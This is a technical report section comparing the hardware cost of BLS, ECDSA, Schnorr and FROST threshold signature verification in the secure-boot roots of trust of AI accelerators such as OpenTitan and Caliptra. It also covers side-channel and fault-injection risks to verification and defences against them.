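Pairing hardware would be slower or larger on BLS12-381 than the results for BN254 and its 256-bit relative suggest. Field elements on those two curves fill four 64-bit words instead of six, so a field multiplication takes 36 word multiplications instead of 78. By the formula that Kammler and colleagues give for their 128-bit multiplier, one multiplication takes 68 cycles at 256 bits and 149 at 381 bits. A circuit like Finesse avoids most of the added delay with a wider multiplier, which takes more area.

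The older curves are also weaker. Kammler and colleagues put the security of theirs at 124 bits in 2009, before mathematicians found a better attack. Sakemi and colleagues now put BN254 at 100 bits or less, so hardware results for BN254 are useful for comparing circuit designs but not for estimating the cost of a new chip.

The small designs are fast enough for firmware. A chip that checks one signature at startup saves about 60 milliseconds by replacing the MIT unit with a Finesse core, but the core takes up more than ten times the area. The fast circuits suit machines that check thousands of signatures per second.

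### How much of an AI accelerator this is

Nvidia gives the die area of its H100 accelerator as 814 mm². The MIT unit's 0.2 mm² would be 0.025% of that, and the largest estimate for a Finesse core, 4.8 mm² at 40 nm, would be 0.6%. Both shares would be smaller if the units were built on the H100's process, which fits far more gates into the same area than a 40 nm process does.

The pairing unit is large relative to a root of trust. On the MIT chip, the RISC-V processor and its peripherals take up 52 kGE, the SHA-256 unit 23 kGE and the AES encryption unit 12 kGE, for a total of 87 kGE. Adding the 112 kGE pairing unit to a root of trust of that size would more than double its logic. The extra logic would hardly affect the price of an accelerator, but it would give engineers more to review and test in the block on which the chip's security depends.

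### Costs that area leaves out

A pairing circuit needs instructions, which cannot be changed once they are in a boot ROM. Banerjee and Chandrakasan kept their code compact, with 768 short instructions for the larger fields and curve operations and 22 constants, about 3.4 KB in total. They built both tables from logic gates, which took 6 kGE instead of the roughly 40 kGE a conventional ROM would have needed. Finesse fully unrolls its loops, so instruction memory fills half of a one-core design. With either design, the boot code must also decode the signature, run the subgroup check and handle errors.

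Pairing hardware is hard to test thoroughly. Lavice and colleagues tested each level of their design, starting with field operations, and then checked that e(P, aQ) = e(aP, Q) for random values. This last test catches most errors, but a circuit that always returned 1 would pass it and then accept every forged signature. The manufacturer therefore also has to compare the chip's results with those of independent software, as Pan and colleagues did with three cryptographic libraries, and confirm that the chip rejects invalid signatures.

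Random tests can also miss errors that depend on rare inputs. If a 64-bit adder mishandles a carry only when one word is all ones, a random word triggers the error on average once in 2⁶⁴ tries. Ruling out such errors takes specially chosen test values or a proof that the circuit is correct. For a manufacturer with no experience of pairings, this work could easily cost more than the silicon.

**Certification.** Some customers buy only chips that an independent laboratory has evaluated for security. The laboratory would also have to examine the pairing unit and its code, including how they behave under physical attack. Reusing a big-number unit that has already passed an evaluation should reduce this work, since only the program is new.

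Chip companies often license cryptographic blocks instead of designing them, and ECDSA blocks are a standard product. For pairings, a company would more likely have to adapt a research design or program a general unit. Open designs make both options easier. Pan and colleagues have published Finesse, though they leave the physical security of the finished chip to whoever builds it. In March 2026, ZeroRISC (2026) released the design of a programmable coprocessor for classical and post-quantum public-key algorithms. A manufacturer that adopted it would probably have to write and test the pairing program itself.

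Changing the curve adds to these costs. *Template-Based Design Optimization for Selecting Pairing-Friendly Curve Parameters* (Fukuda and Ikeda, 2024) automated the design of pairing circuits because no standard had settled which parameters to use. *Estimating Pairing Security and Hardware Implementation Cost by Design Automation Technique* (Fukuda and Ikeda, 2025) used the method to compare BLS24 curves with the family that includes BLS12-381. At 128-bit security, BLS24 gave smaller circuits because its primes are shorter, while the other family gave lower latency and power. Finesse can compile a pairing program for a new curve in under a minute, which saves a designer months before manufacture. However, a chip with a fixed multiplier width and a program in ROM can't switch to a new curve after it is made.

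## Cost compared with ECDSA and Schnorr verification

A pairing unit can be small and fast enough for checking firmware, but most roots of trust already support a signature check that needs less computation. Checking an ECDSA or Schnorr signature takes two point multiplications on an ordinary elliptic curve, with no pairing and no hashing to the curve. The speed advantage depends heavily on the hardware. One BLS check takes about as long as five ECDSA or Schnorr checks on some engines, and as long as more than a hundred in software on a small processor.

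### The two equations

In both ECDSA and Schnorr, the public key is again D = dG, where d is the private key and multipliers are taken modulo q, the number of points in the group.

An ECDSA signer picks a secret nonce k, computes R = kG and takes r to be the x-coordinate of R modulo q. If h is the firmware's digest, the signature consists of r and

s = (h + rd)/k.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the verifier inverts s, computes

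R′ = (h/s)·G + (r/s)·D

and accepts if the x-coordinate of R′, modulo q, equals r. This works because h/s + (r/s)·d = (h + rd)/s = k, so R′ is the signer's point R.

A Schnorr signer also starts from R = kG, but then computes c by hashing R, D and the message together. The signature consists of R and

s = k + cd.

A Schnorr verifier computes c and accepts if sG = R + cD. Ed25519, the best-known Schnorr-type signature, uses a curve with especially fast addition formulas.

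The chip can compute the two products together. It adds G and D once, then reads the bits of both multipliers in parallel, doubling a running total at every bit and adding G, D or G + D as the bits require. For 5G + 3D, with the binary multipliers 101 and 011, it starts with G, doubles and adds D to get 2G + D, then doubles and adds G + D to get 5G + 3D.

On P-256, the most common ECDSA curve, verifying a signature takes about 256 doublings at 8 field multiplications each. Three out of four pairs of bits contain a 1, so it also takes about 192 additions at 11 multiplications each. That makes 4,160 multiplications, and inverting s brings the total to about 4,500. On the larger curve P-384, the total is about 6,800.

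A BLS check takes about 26,000 modular multiplications, including decompression and the subgroup check. Numbers on BLS12-381 and P-384 fill six 64-bit words, while those on P-256 fill four. An estimate based on the word counts from the MIT pairing chip puts a BLS check at about 13 times the work of a P-256 check and 4 times that of a P-384 check. The real ratios should be somewhat higher, because the primes used by P-256 and P-384 allow faster modular reduction than the BLS12-381 prime.

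### OpenTitan's coprocessor

OpenTitan runs ECDSA on a coprocessor called OTBN (OpenTitan Big Number accelerator). OpenTitan describes it as a processor for RSA and elliptic-curve code, with its own instruction set and 32 registers of 256 bits each. Abdulrahman, Oberhansl and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* that OTBN's multiplier handles only 64 bits at a time, the same width as the MIT chip's multiplier.

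*Future of PQC on OpenTitan*, an article by the company zeroRISC, gives 4.2 milliseconds for verifying an ECDSA P-256 signature at 100 MHz, or about 420,000 cycles. Verifying an RSA signature with a 3,072-bit key takes 2.4 milliseconds. According to Business Wire, zeroRISC's software library also supports Ed25519, a Schnorr-type scheme, so OpenTitan's coprocessor can evidently verify Schnorr signatures.

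Nobody seems to have published a pairing for OTBN, but its cost can be estimated from the ECDSA result, which works out at about 93 cycles per field multiplication, including all overheads. Multiplying six-word numbers takes 78 word multiplications instead of 36, which suggests about 200 cycles per field multiplication. A BLS check would then take about 5.3 million cycles, or 53 milliseconds at 100 MHz. That is close to the MIT unit's 5.7 million, as expected given that the multipliers have the same width. The estimate could be optimistic, because a 381-bit number doesn't fit in one OTBN register.

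On the first production chip, OpenTitan's OTBN coprocessor would have had too little data memory for the pairing. It had 4 KiB, and the 110 numbers that Lavice and colleagues' pairing kept in memory would take about 5.3 KB at 48 bytes each. OpenTitan's designers have since enlarged the data memory to 32 KiB and the instruction memory from 8 to 16 KiB for quantum-resistant signatures. The data memory should now be ample, but the instruction memory may still be tight.

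In *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains OpenTitan, puts the planned extensions to OTBN at about 604 kGE, a 99% increase in the block's size. The original must therefore have been about 610 kGE, roughly 30% of it memory. Its remaining logic is nearly four times the size of the MIT pairing unit, but OTBN also has to handle RSA and protect secret keys. The arithmetic takes up a small part of the block. In Abdulrahman and colleagues' synthesis for a 7 nm process, the unit with the multiplier has an area of about 0.0024 mm².

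OpenTitan also has a time limit for secure boot. Some devices that plug into a PCIe slot must finish secure boot within 120 milliseconds of power-on, and lowRISC reports a target of 100. Two boot stages each need a signature check, so at 100 MHz each check can take at most 5 million cycles. A BLS check would slightly exceed that limit. With the witness that replaces most of the final exponentiation, it would take about 3.2 million cycles, which is within the limit. A root of trust inside a larger chip can use more cycles in the same time because its clock is faster. In a 7 nm process, the enlarged OTBN reached 580 MHz in synthesis. At that speed, a BLS check would take 9 milliseconds and an ECDSA check 0.7.

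### Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine

Caliptra has a fixed circuit for P-384 instead of a programmable coprocessor. Its specification lists 1,223,938 cycles for an ECDSA verification, or 3.06 milliseconds at 400 MHz.

The other figures in the specification suggest that a check could be much faster. Generating a key takes 909,648 cycles, most of them for a single point multiplication. The engine pads the secret multiplier with random bits, from 384 to 576, to hide it from anyone measuring the power supply. A verifier has no secrets to hide, so its two multipliers stay at 384 bits each, or 768 in total, a third more than 576. The check takes 35% more cycles than key generation, so the engine evidently computes the two products one after the other. It also does an addition and a doubling for every bit, or 1,536 point operations in total. Computing the products together would take about 670 point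 operations, which would reduce the check to perhaps 540,000 cycles.

The engine can't compute pairings, because its control logic is also in hardware and supports only one curve. A Caliptra chip could run the pairing on its RISC-V processor instead. At 400 MHz, this would take about 1.3 seconds if the processor needs as many cycles as the one in the zkmcu benchmark. Adding a unit like MIT's would cut the time to 14 milliseconds if the unit can also run at 400 MHz.

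Schnorr signatures shouldn't need any new arithmetic hardware. The engine computes (h/s)·G + (r/s)·D and returns the x-coordinate. If the boot code passes 1 for the ECDSA value s, the Schnorr value s for h, and −c for r, the engine returns the x-coordinate of sG − cD, which for a valid Schnorr signature is the x-coordinate of R. A designer would still have to write the code that computes c, and define a Schnorr format for P-384 that compares only x-coordinates.

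Dedicated ECDSA circuits can be faster than either engine, or much smaller. *Efficient FPGA-based ECDSA Verification Engine for Permissioned Blockchains* (2021) describes a P-256 circuit that takes about 190,000 cycles per check and handles 1,315 signatures a second. Ansari cites a design of about 9,000 gates, a twelfth of the logic in the MIT pairing unit. Even a complete root of trust is small compared with an AI accelerator. CHIPS Alliance's entire Caliptra block takes up well under 1 mm² in a 7 nm process, according to an engineer who spoke to the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

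### What AI accelerators use

Caliptra is the best public guide to which signatures AI accelerators will check. Slides from CHIPS Alliance list GPUs among its target devices and name AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which design AI chips, as the founding companies. Any accelerator that includes Caliptra has an engine for P-384 ECDSA.

However, founding the project doesn't commit a company to using the block in a particular product. No public document appears to specify which signature scheme the boot ROM of any leading AI accelerator uses. OpenTitan and Caliptra are therefore stand-ins for these chips.

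### Laptops and microcontrollers

In the BLS internet draft, Boneh and colleagues report that verifying an ECDSA signature takes 79 microseconds on "a typical laptop" and verifying a BLS signature takes 2,700, about 34 times as long. These figures are old, and the draft doesn't name the laptop or the software.

Both schemes have become faster since. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) reports a median of 33 microseconds for an ECDSA check. For BLS, a reasonable modern figure is 1.12 milliseconds, which Das and Ren measured for checking one partial signature on a rented server. Their figure applies here because checking a partial signature is an ordinary BLS check against a key share's public value. The ratio is again 34, but the two figures come from different machines, so the agreement is partly luck.

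ECDSA verification time also depends on the curve. *Assessing the Impact of Post-Quantum Digital Signature Algorithms on Blockchains* (2025) measured 0.057 milliseconds per check on one laptop at the lowest security level, which is that of P-256, and 0.25 milliseconds at the level of P-384. On an Arm laptop, the times were 0.079 and 0.74 milliseconds. The arithmetic alone accounts for a factor of little more than three, so the rest must come from the greater effort programmers have put into optimizing P-256. Das and Ren's BLS time is only 4.5 times as long as the P-384 time on the first laptop.

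The gap is largest on small processors without a big-number unit. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) tested Ed25519 on several boards. With the Monocypher library, a check took 40 milliseconds (2.6 million cycles) on an Arm microcontroller and 41 milliseconds (3.0 million cycles) on a RISC-V one. Scaling up the zkmcu pairing times gives about 150 million cycles for a BLS check on a small Arm processor and 500 million on a small RISC-V one, or about 60 and 170 times as many as Ed25519. Better pairing software would probably reduce these ratios.

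Ed25519 verification can also be much slower when the code has to fit in a small ROM. A different library, C25519, took up 5.6 KB instead of 13.9 KB, but needed 173 million cycles per verification on an ESP32 board, which is slower than the estimate for BLS on the Arm processor.

### How many signatures equal one BLS check

Suppose t approvers must sign. With ordinary signatures, the chip needs t times the time of one check, T. With BLS it needs one check, which takes T′, plus a few point additions if the approvers have separate keys. Ignoring the additions, BLS is faster when

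t > T′/T.

| Where the check runs | One ordinary check | One BLS check | Break-even number of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, figures in the internet draft | 79 µs | 2,700 µs | 34 |
| Recent libraries, lowest security level | 33 to 79 µs | 1,120 µs | 14 to 34 |
| OTBN, P-256 | 0.42 million cycles | 5.3 million cycles (estimate) | 13 |
| Caliptra's P-384 engine and a unit like MIT's | 1.22 million cycles | 5.7 million cycles | 5 |
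| Small Arm processor, Ed25519 | 2.6 million cycles | 150 million cycles (estimate) | 60 |
| Small RISC-V processor, Ed25519 | 3.0 million cycles | 500 million cycles (estimate) | 170 |

The witness method cuts the work of a BLS check by about 40%, which lowers the break-even to about 8 signatures on OTBN and 3 in the Caliptra row. Caliptra's break-even is low mainly because its ECDSA engine computes the two products separately. Computing them together would raise the break-even without a witness from 5 to about 11.

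A large enough pairing circuit would need fewer cycles than the FPGA circuit for ECDSA, regardless of the number of signatures. The estimate for Finesse is that one of its large cores would check a BLS signature in about 135,000 cycles, which is fewer than the FPGA circuit needs for one ECDSA signature.

Schnorr verifiers can also save time by checking signatures in a batch, as a BLS combiner can. They multiply each signature's equation by a random number, add up the equations and check the sum, so the chip does only one point doubling per bit for the whole batch. For five signatures, this saves roughly a quarter of the work.

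### Five approvals out of nine

On OTBN, five P-256 checks take 21 milliseconds and one BLS check takes about 53, or 32 with a witness. On a Caliptra chip at 400 MHz, five P-384 checks take 15.3 milliseconds and one BLS check on a unit like MIT's would take 14.4. BLS is clearly slower on OTBN and about as fast on Caliptra, where it also needs an extra circuit of more than 100 kGE.

BLS doesn't have much of an advantage in update size either. The table assumes that all keys are compressed and that the fuses hold only a hash of them, so the keys are sent with the firmware.

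| Design | Public keys (bytes) | Signatures (bytes) | List of signers (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ECDSA signatures, P-384 | 441 | 480 | 2 | 923 |
| Five ECDSA signatures, P-256 | 297 | 320 | 2 | 619 |
| Five Ed25519 signatures | 288 | 320 | 2 | 610 |
| Summed BLS signature, keys in G2 | 864 | 48 | 2 | 914 |
| Threshold BLS | 96 | 48 | none | 144 |
| Threshold Schnorr, Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | none | 96 |

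When BLS keys are in G2, their larger size outweighs the space saved by summing the signatures. With n approvers and t signatures, Ed25519 needs 32n + 64t bytes for keys and signatures, while BLS needs 96n + 48. BLS would be smaller only if 64t were more than 64n + 48, which is impossible because t can't exceed n. With keys in G1 and nine approvers, BLS is smaller when at least four sign, but the chip then has to hash into G2.

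If the chip stores the keys themselves, the update carries only signatures, which take 48 bytes with BLS and 320 with Ed25519. But the BLS keys take up 864 bytes of protected memory, compared with 288 for Ed25519.

The threshold schemes need far less data than lists of individual signatures, and threshold Schnorr needs the least. Threshold Schnorr is also faster to verify on a chip than threshold BLS and takes less circuit area, because it uses one ordinary Schnorr verification instead of pairings.

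### Threshold Schnorr

Schnorr signing is easier to split among several holders than ECDSA signing because s = k + cd contains no product of two secrets. If each holder has a share of k and of d, each can compute a share of s without the others. ECDSA divides by the secret k, so its threshold versions require the holders to exchange more messages.

Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published the leading threshold Schnorr scheme, FROST, in 2020. The holders have shares f(i) of the key, as in threshold BLS, and sign as follows:

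1. Each signer i picks two random nonces, aᵢ and bᵢ, and sends the points aᵢG and bᵢG to the combiner.
2. The combiner sends every signer the message and the complete list of these points.
3. Each signer hashes the message and the list to get a factor ρⱼ for every signer j. The signer adds up R = Σ (aⱼG + ρⱼbⱼG), hashes R, the public key and the message to get c, and returns zᵢ = aᵢ + ρᵢbᵢ + cλᵢf(i), where λᵢ is the Lagrange coefficient. The signer then deletes both nonces.
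4. The combiner adds up s = Σ zᵢ. The signature is R and s.

Since Σ λᵢf(i) = d, the signers' replies add up to k + cd, and the chip checks the result as it would a signature from one person. The factors ρ tie each signer's nonces to this message and this group of signers. Without them, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the replies into a forgery.

The 2-of-3 key from the BLS example shows the addition at work, if one leaves out the factors ρ. The points are multiples of H = (8, 3), the private key is 5, and holders 1 and 2 have the shares 2 and 6 with weights 2 and 6. Suppose their nonces are 3 and 1, so R = 4H, and the hash gives c = 3. Modulo 7, they return

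z₁ = 3 + 3·2·2 = 15 = 1 and z₂ = 1 + 3·6·6 = 109 = 4,

so s = 5. The chip computes 5H on one side and 4H + 3·5H = 19H = 5H on the other, and accepts.

FROST's second round is a burden for people who keep their keys offline. A courier has to visit each holder twice, once to collect nonce points and again with the list of everyone's points, whereas BLS needs only one visit. The signing group also can't change partway through. If one of five signers doesn't reply in the third step, the others must discard their nonces and start again with a new group, because both the weights and c depend on who is signing.

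The holders can reduce signing to one round by preparing nonces in advance. Each publishes a batch of perhaps a hundred pairs of points and uses one pair per signature. But each machine then has to keep its unused nonces secret for months and track which ones it has used. Each reply is an equation in three unknowns, aᵢ, bᵢ and f(i), so a machine that uses the same pair for three signatures can reveal its key share.

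A single signer can avoid the problem by deriving the nonce from the private key and the message, as Ed25519 does. FROST signers can't safely do this, because a dishonest signer could change their own nonce points and request another signature on the same message, which would change c while the honest signers' nonces stayed the same.

FROST is better suited than threshold BLS to a rule that everybody must sign. It doesn't need an honest majority, so the threshold can be 9 of 9 as well as 5 of 9. Like threshold BLS, it has the drawback that the final signature doesn't show who signed.

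### Signing on a microcontroller

The table compares the two schemes in the microcontroller test by Gallay and colleagues, who worked with the Swiss research centre CSEM.

| | Threshold BLS | FROST |
|---|---|---|
| Signing time with t signers | 0.94 + 0.4t seconds | 0.036 + 0.11t seconds |
| Time with 5 signers | 2.94 seconds | 0.59 seconds |
| Time with 9 signers | 4.54 seconds | 1.03 seconds |
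| Communication | 196 bytes | 168 bytes |
| Rounds | one broadcast by each device | two, or one with prepared nonces |

The BLS time probably includes combining the partial signatures, because it grows by 0.4 seconds per signer, while a holder's own work doesn't depend on how many others sign. In a firmware council, a server would do the combining, and a holder's device would need at most about a second.

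The published results appear to swap the labels for private key and signature sizes. They list a 96-byte private key and a 32-byte signature for BLS, and a 64-byte private key and a 32-byte signature for FROST. If the labels are reversed, both schemes have their usual sizes. In that case, the BLS test used 96-byte signatures, and a council using 48-byte signatures should see shorter times.

Gallay and colleagues do not consider the complexity of BLS verification a major setback, because in their application small devices sign and other parties verify the results. With firmware, however, the small device has to verify, while the signers can use any computer.

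### Which option suits whom

For chips already designed, the signature scheme is mostly fixed, possibly for a long time. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* notes that a chip designed today may be in use for 20 years. If the ROM accepts only ECDSA, the holders can share that key with a threshold ECDSA protocol and accept the extra rounds. Alternatively, the ROM could start a first piece of firmware under an ordinary signature, and that firmware could count the council's approvals. OTBN is programmable, so the firmware could use Schnorr or, with enough memory, BLS.

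Small councils whose members distrust each other are probably best off with separate ordinary signatures. Each state can generate its own key on hardware it trusts, without a joint key ceremony, and sign offline in one step. Everyone can see who approved an update. BLS is no more convenient for the signers, and with nine members the chip can easily check five signatures.

FROST suits a group that wants one public key and can get its members online together, such as a manufacturer that splits its release key among several offices. It gives the chip the least work of any joint scheme and lets the group replace members without changing the chip's fuses.

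Threshold BLS is worth considering when a council wants the same freedom to change its members but can't rely on them to be online together or to manage nonces safely. An international council with offline keys might well be in this position. Every chip would have to include a pairing check, and run it at every start if the check is in the boot sequence, so that the signers could avoid a second round of messages a few times a year.

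BLS has its clearest advantage with large councils. If 51 of 100 members must approve, OTBN would take 214 milliseconds to verify their separate P-256 signatures, four times as long as one BLS check. FROST would need the same 51 members to complete both rounds. Proposals for governing AI chips have so far involved far fewer approvers.

Ordinary signatures may also not remain the alternative that takes the fewest resources to verify. Saarinen's *Accelerating SLH-DSA by Two Orders of Magnitude with a Single Hash Unit* found that a small accelerator for quantum-resistant, hash-based signatures generally verifies faster than ECDSA hardware on comparable roots of trust.

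## Side channels and induced faults during verification

A chip that verifies the BLS signature on a firmware update holds no signing key. It uses a public key, a message and a signature, all of which anyone may copy. An attacker who measures the chip's power use during the pairing learns only values that anyone could compute from the same update, and none of them helps to forge a signature. The remaining attack is to induce a fault that makes the chip accept unapproved firmware. Leakage is a serious risk for the holders of key shares, however, because their shares are secret.

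### When the verifying chip does hold a secret

Some manufacturers both sign and encrypt their firmware. The bootloader decrypts the image with a key embedded in the device, and Cruz points out that power measurements can expose such secrets. The decryption needs protection whichever signature scheme the chip uses.

Hardware shared with secret-key operations is another exception. OpenTitan's OTBN coprocessor and Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine also compute with the chip's own secret keys. If a pairing program runs on the same unit, the boot code has to clear the unit's memory between tasks, and the designer can't remove protections just because verification doesn't need them.

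### Earlier attacks on pairings

The literature on attacking pairings is large enough to worry chip designers, but most of it is about encryption. In identity-based encryption, a sender encrypts a message to a name or an email address, and the recipient decrypts it by pairing part of the ciphertext with a secret point. Page and Vercauteren studied pairings in *Fault and Side-Channel Attacks on Pairing Based Cryptography* (2004) because such schemes seemed well suited to smart cards, which an attacker can hold and measure.

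Günther (2016), in *Physical attacks on pairing-based cryptography*, describes how the measurement attacks work. The attacker supplies one input of the pairing, guesses part of the other, secret input, predicts the power use that each guess implies, and keeps the guess whose prediction best matches the measurements. Günther reports that Unterluggauer and Wenger carried out such an attack in 2014, on an FPGA and on an Arm Cortex-M0.

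In *A Practical Second-Order Fault Attack against a Real-World Pairing Implementation*, Blömer, Gomes da Silva and colleagues (2014) used faults to disturb both the Miller loop and the final exponentiation on a small microcontroller. Günther calls this the first practical fault attack on a complete pairing. In his 2014 talk *Tampering attacks in pairing-based cryptography*, Blömer stressed that the secret in these attacks is one of the pairing's two input points.

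The four inputs to a signature check, σ, g2, H(m) and pk, are all public, so there is no secret point for these methods to recover. Günther makes the same observation about most pairing-based signature schemes, which use the pairing only for verification. The attacks would become relevant if a manufacturer also used the pairing unit to decrypt.

### What the MIT chip's protections cost

Banerjee and Chandrakasan designed their chip for encryption as well as signatures, so they protected it against leakage.

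The basic protection is a fixed sequence of operations. Günther illustrates the need for it with a power trace from a microcontroller raising a number to a secret exponent. Each 1 in the exponent produces a wide pulse and each 0 a narrow one, so the secret can be read from the trace. The MIT chip avoids this by performing an addition for every bit, whether or not the result is used.

An attacker can still average many measurements to find weaker correlations. The chip makes this harder by randomising its intermediate values. It multiplies the coordinates that represent a point by a random number, which changes the stored values but not the point. It splits a secret multiplier k into s and k − s, with a new random s each time. In the 2-of-3 example, holder 2 might compute 6H as 2H + 4H one time and as 5H + H the next. For pairings, the chip picks a random a, sets b = 1/a modulo r and computes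 e(aP, bQ), which equals e(P, Q) because ab = 1 modulo r.

| Protection | Extra work | Verify-only unit | Signer's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of operations | included in the chip's normal timings | not needed | needed |
| Randomised coordinates | a few multiplications | optional | needed |
| Split multiplier | about 10%, including randomised coordinates | not needed | needed |
| Blinded pairing inputs | about 20,500 multiplications per pairing | not needed | not needed |

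The last row is an estimate from Banerjee and Chandrakasan's operation counts. A plain pairing takes 15,389 field multiplications, and blinding adds one point multiplication in G1, one in G2 and an inversion, so a blinded pairing should take 2.3 times as much work. They describe this as 2.3 times "additional overhead", but they report 122.1 µJ without blinding and 276.2 µJ with it, so 2.3 is the ratio of the blinded total to the unblinded one.

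With all protections on, they recorded half a million power traces and compared the traces for a fixed input with those for random inputs. The statistical test found no first-order leakage, meaning it found no single moment at which power use depended on the data. This does not rule out attacks that combine measurements from several moments. *First Practical Side-channel Attack to Defeat Point Randomization* (Jauvart, Fournier and Goubin, 2017) showed that randomising points does not fully protect pairings with a secret input.

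Blinding the pairings is the protection that requires the most computation, and neither side of a firmware scheme needs it. The chip has no secret point to blind, and the signers don't compute pairings with their keys. Blinding both pairings of a signature check would increase the work from 24,336 to about 65,000 multiplications, or from 60 to 160 milliseconds on the MIT chip at 90 MHz. A verify-only unit can also add only at the bits that require it. In the subgroup check, adding at every bit would take about 2,900 multiplications instead of 1,050.

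### The signers' devices

A signer's device multiplies H(m) by a secret share, and Boneh and colleagues recommend that it do so in constant time. BLS signing has no nonce to protect, but the device uses the same share as the multiplier for every signature, so an attacker can combine measurements from many signatures. Splitting the multiplier prevents simple averaging of those measurements, and the 10% more work it requires matters little for a device that signs a few updates a year.

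The low signing rate offers some protection. A council member who approves four updates a year gives an eavesdropper four measurements in that time, while the MIT test used half a million. The danger is greater if someone steals the device and can make it sign on demand.

Faults can also expose a signing key. Günther attacked a BLS signing program on a microcontroller by inducing a fault while it mapped the message to a curve point. The fault moved the computation to a much weaker curve, where the faulty signature revealed the key. A second fault bypassed the check that the result was on the correct curve. Günther found that curves whose equations have no x term, such as BLS12-381, were the easiest targets, and that one faulty signature could be enough to recover the key.

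The hash-to-curve procedure in RFC 9380 works differently from the one Günther attacked, so the attack shouldn't carry over unchanged. A signer can still guard against faulty signatures in general by having a separate computer test each partial signature against the signer's public share before release and delete any that fail. This takes about a millisecond on a server. If the test were left to the combiner, outsiders would already have the faulty value.

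### Does a longer check give an attacker more chances?

A chip that rejects every forged signature in the laboratory can still accept one if an attacker induces a fault at the right moment. Researchers have defeated boot checks on commercial chips this way. *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault attacks, cites a 2016 conference talk on bypassing secure boot. The threat is the same for ECDSA, Schnorr and BLS because verification under each scheme gives the boot code a yes-or-no result.

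On OTBN, a BLS check would take about 53 milliseconds and an ECDSA check takes 4.2, so an attacker would have nearly 13 times as long to cause an error. Most of those errors would be useless, because the check passes only if the product of the pairings is exactly 1. A random error in the arithmetic leaves a practically random result, and the chance that it equals 1 is about one in 2²⁵⁵.

Errors are more dangerous when they affect a decision. *Rewrite to Reinforce* (2020) reports simulated faults in a small bootloader that hashes a block of memory and compares the hash with an expected value. The simulation skipped single instructions and flipped single bits, and every weakness it exposed involved a conditional jump, where the program chooses between two paths. In *InjectV* (2026), Lentini, Fardo and colleagues also focus their fault simulator for RISC-V processors on decisions, counters and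 comparisons.

In early trials of an encryption scheme for *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026), setting one value in a comparison to zero bypassed authentication. After the developers added redundant comparisons, none of 2,678 simulated faults bypassed it. These included 100 random errors in an intermediate decryption result, all of which led to a safe rejection. None of these experiments involved a pairing, but they suggest that the final comparison needs more protection than the 24,000 multiplications before it.

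Some errors are exceptions because they are far from random. The Miller loop starts with f = 1, and 1 is also the final answer that means "valid". If a chip skipped the computation, an old 1 in memory could be mistaken for the result. The boot code should therefore fill the result's memory with a failing value beforehand and confirm afterwards that every stage ran. Designers also have to test cleared registers specifically, because random errors would almost never produce them.

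Some critical decisions are made outside the signature check. *Combining static analysis and dynamic symbolic execution in a toolchain* (2023) examines the bootloader of WooKey, an open-source secure USB device. A single fault in the code that chooses between two stored firmware versions could make the device start the outdated one, which had a genuine signature. The developers then doubled the tests in critical functions, but the analysis still found 12 paths to a successful attack. It found the same 12 after the search was narrowed from 485 possible fault locations to 45.

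The count of approvals is another such decision, whether the chip counts separate signatures or the marks on a list of signers.

### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence against induced faults is to check the signature twice and accept it only if both checks pass. The repeated check takes longer with BLS. OpenTitan's target of 100 milliseconds for two boot stages at 100 MHz leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each stage.

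| Check on OTBN at 100 MHz | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-256 | 4.2 ms | 8.4 ms |
| BLS with witness (estimate) | 32 ms | 64 ms |
| BLS (estimate) | 53 ms | 106 ms |

At 580 MHz, the speed OTBN reached in synthesis for a newer process, two full BLS checks would take about 18 milliseconds, which is acceptable.

A slower chip can repeat only the decisions, since random errors in the arithmetic already lead to rejection. Comparing the 576-byte result with 1 a second time takes almost no time. OpenTitan uses this kind of repetition elsewhere. Its first updatable boot stage rechecks certain values immediately after a branch has matched them, as *Mjolnir* (2026) notes.

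A full second run gives better protection against systematic errors, particularly if the chip randomises the coordinates so that the intermediate values differ. Randomisation would require a change to the witness method, because a witness fits one exact output of the Miller loops and randomised coordinates multiply that output by an unpredictable factor. The final exponentiation would normally remove this factor.

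If a program stores "valid" as 1 and "invalid" as 0, one flipped bit turns a rejection into an approval. A redundant encoding prevents this by using two long patterns that differ in many bits and treating every other value as a failure. It takes a few extra bytes and instructions.

Random delays make it harder to time a fault to the moment when the chip decides whether to accept a signature. If the chip waits a random time of up to a millisecond, then at 100 MHz the decision could fall in any of 100,000 clock cycles. An attacker who has to hit that exact cycle and can restart the chip five times a second would need about five and a half hours on average. With two independent delays and two decisions to hit, the attack would take about 60 years. These figures overstate the protection, because a disturbance can last for several cycles and the chip's power use may show when the delay has ended.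 Leakage from a verifier reveals no key, but it can help an attacker time a fault.

Protecting every instruction would be excessive for a pairing program in a small ROM. *Rewrite to Reinforce* reports that duplicating all instructions increases code size by 300% or more. The paper's targeted changes removed all the weaknesses to skipped instructions, but only half of those to flipped bits. Hardware can also detect disturbances, though Günther cautions that such mechanisms are not always available and that some work only against particular attack techniques.

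A manufacturer has to find the remaining weak points before the ROM is final. Lentini and colleagues' simulator works without a finished chip, and they report that guiding faults towards critical points took 95.8% less time than a conventional search.

### When the code omits an input check

BLS verification can also fail without any physical attack if a programmer leaves out one of the checks that precede the pairing. Boneh and colleagues report that some existing implementations skip the subgroup check on the signature. Those from the blockchain projects Chia and Dfinity do not seem to include it.

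In the 2-of-3 example on the toy curve, the genuine signature was (7, 10). Adding (0, 2), a point outside the group of seven that reaches zero after three steps, gives (2, 5), and adding it again gives (10, 9). A verifier without the subgroup check would accept all three signatures, because the extra point contributes a factor of 1 to the pairing. On BLS12-381, each signature in G1 would have about 2¹²⁶ such variants.

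A variant of a signature is valid only for the message that the key-share holders signed, so an attacker can't use it to install new firmware. But if a manufacturer blocked a withdrawn update by listing its signature, anyone could still install the update with a variant. Blocking the image's hash or version number avoids this.

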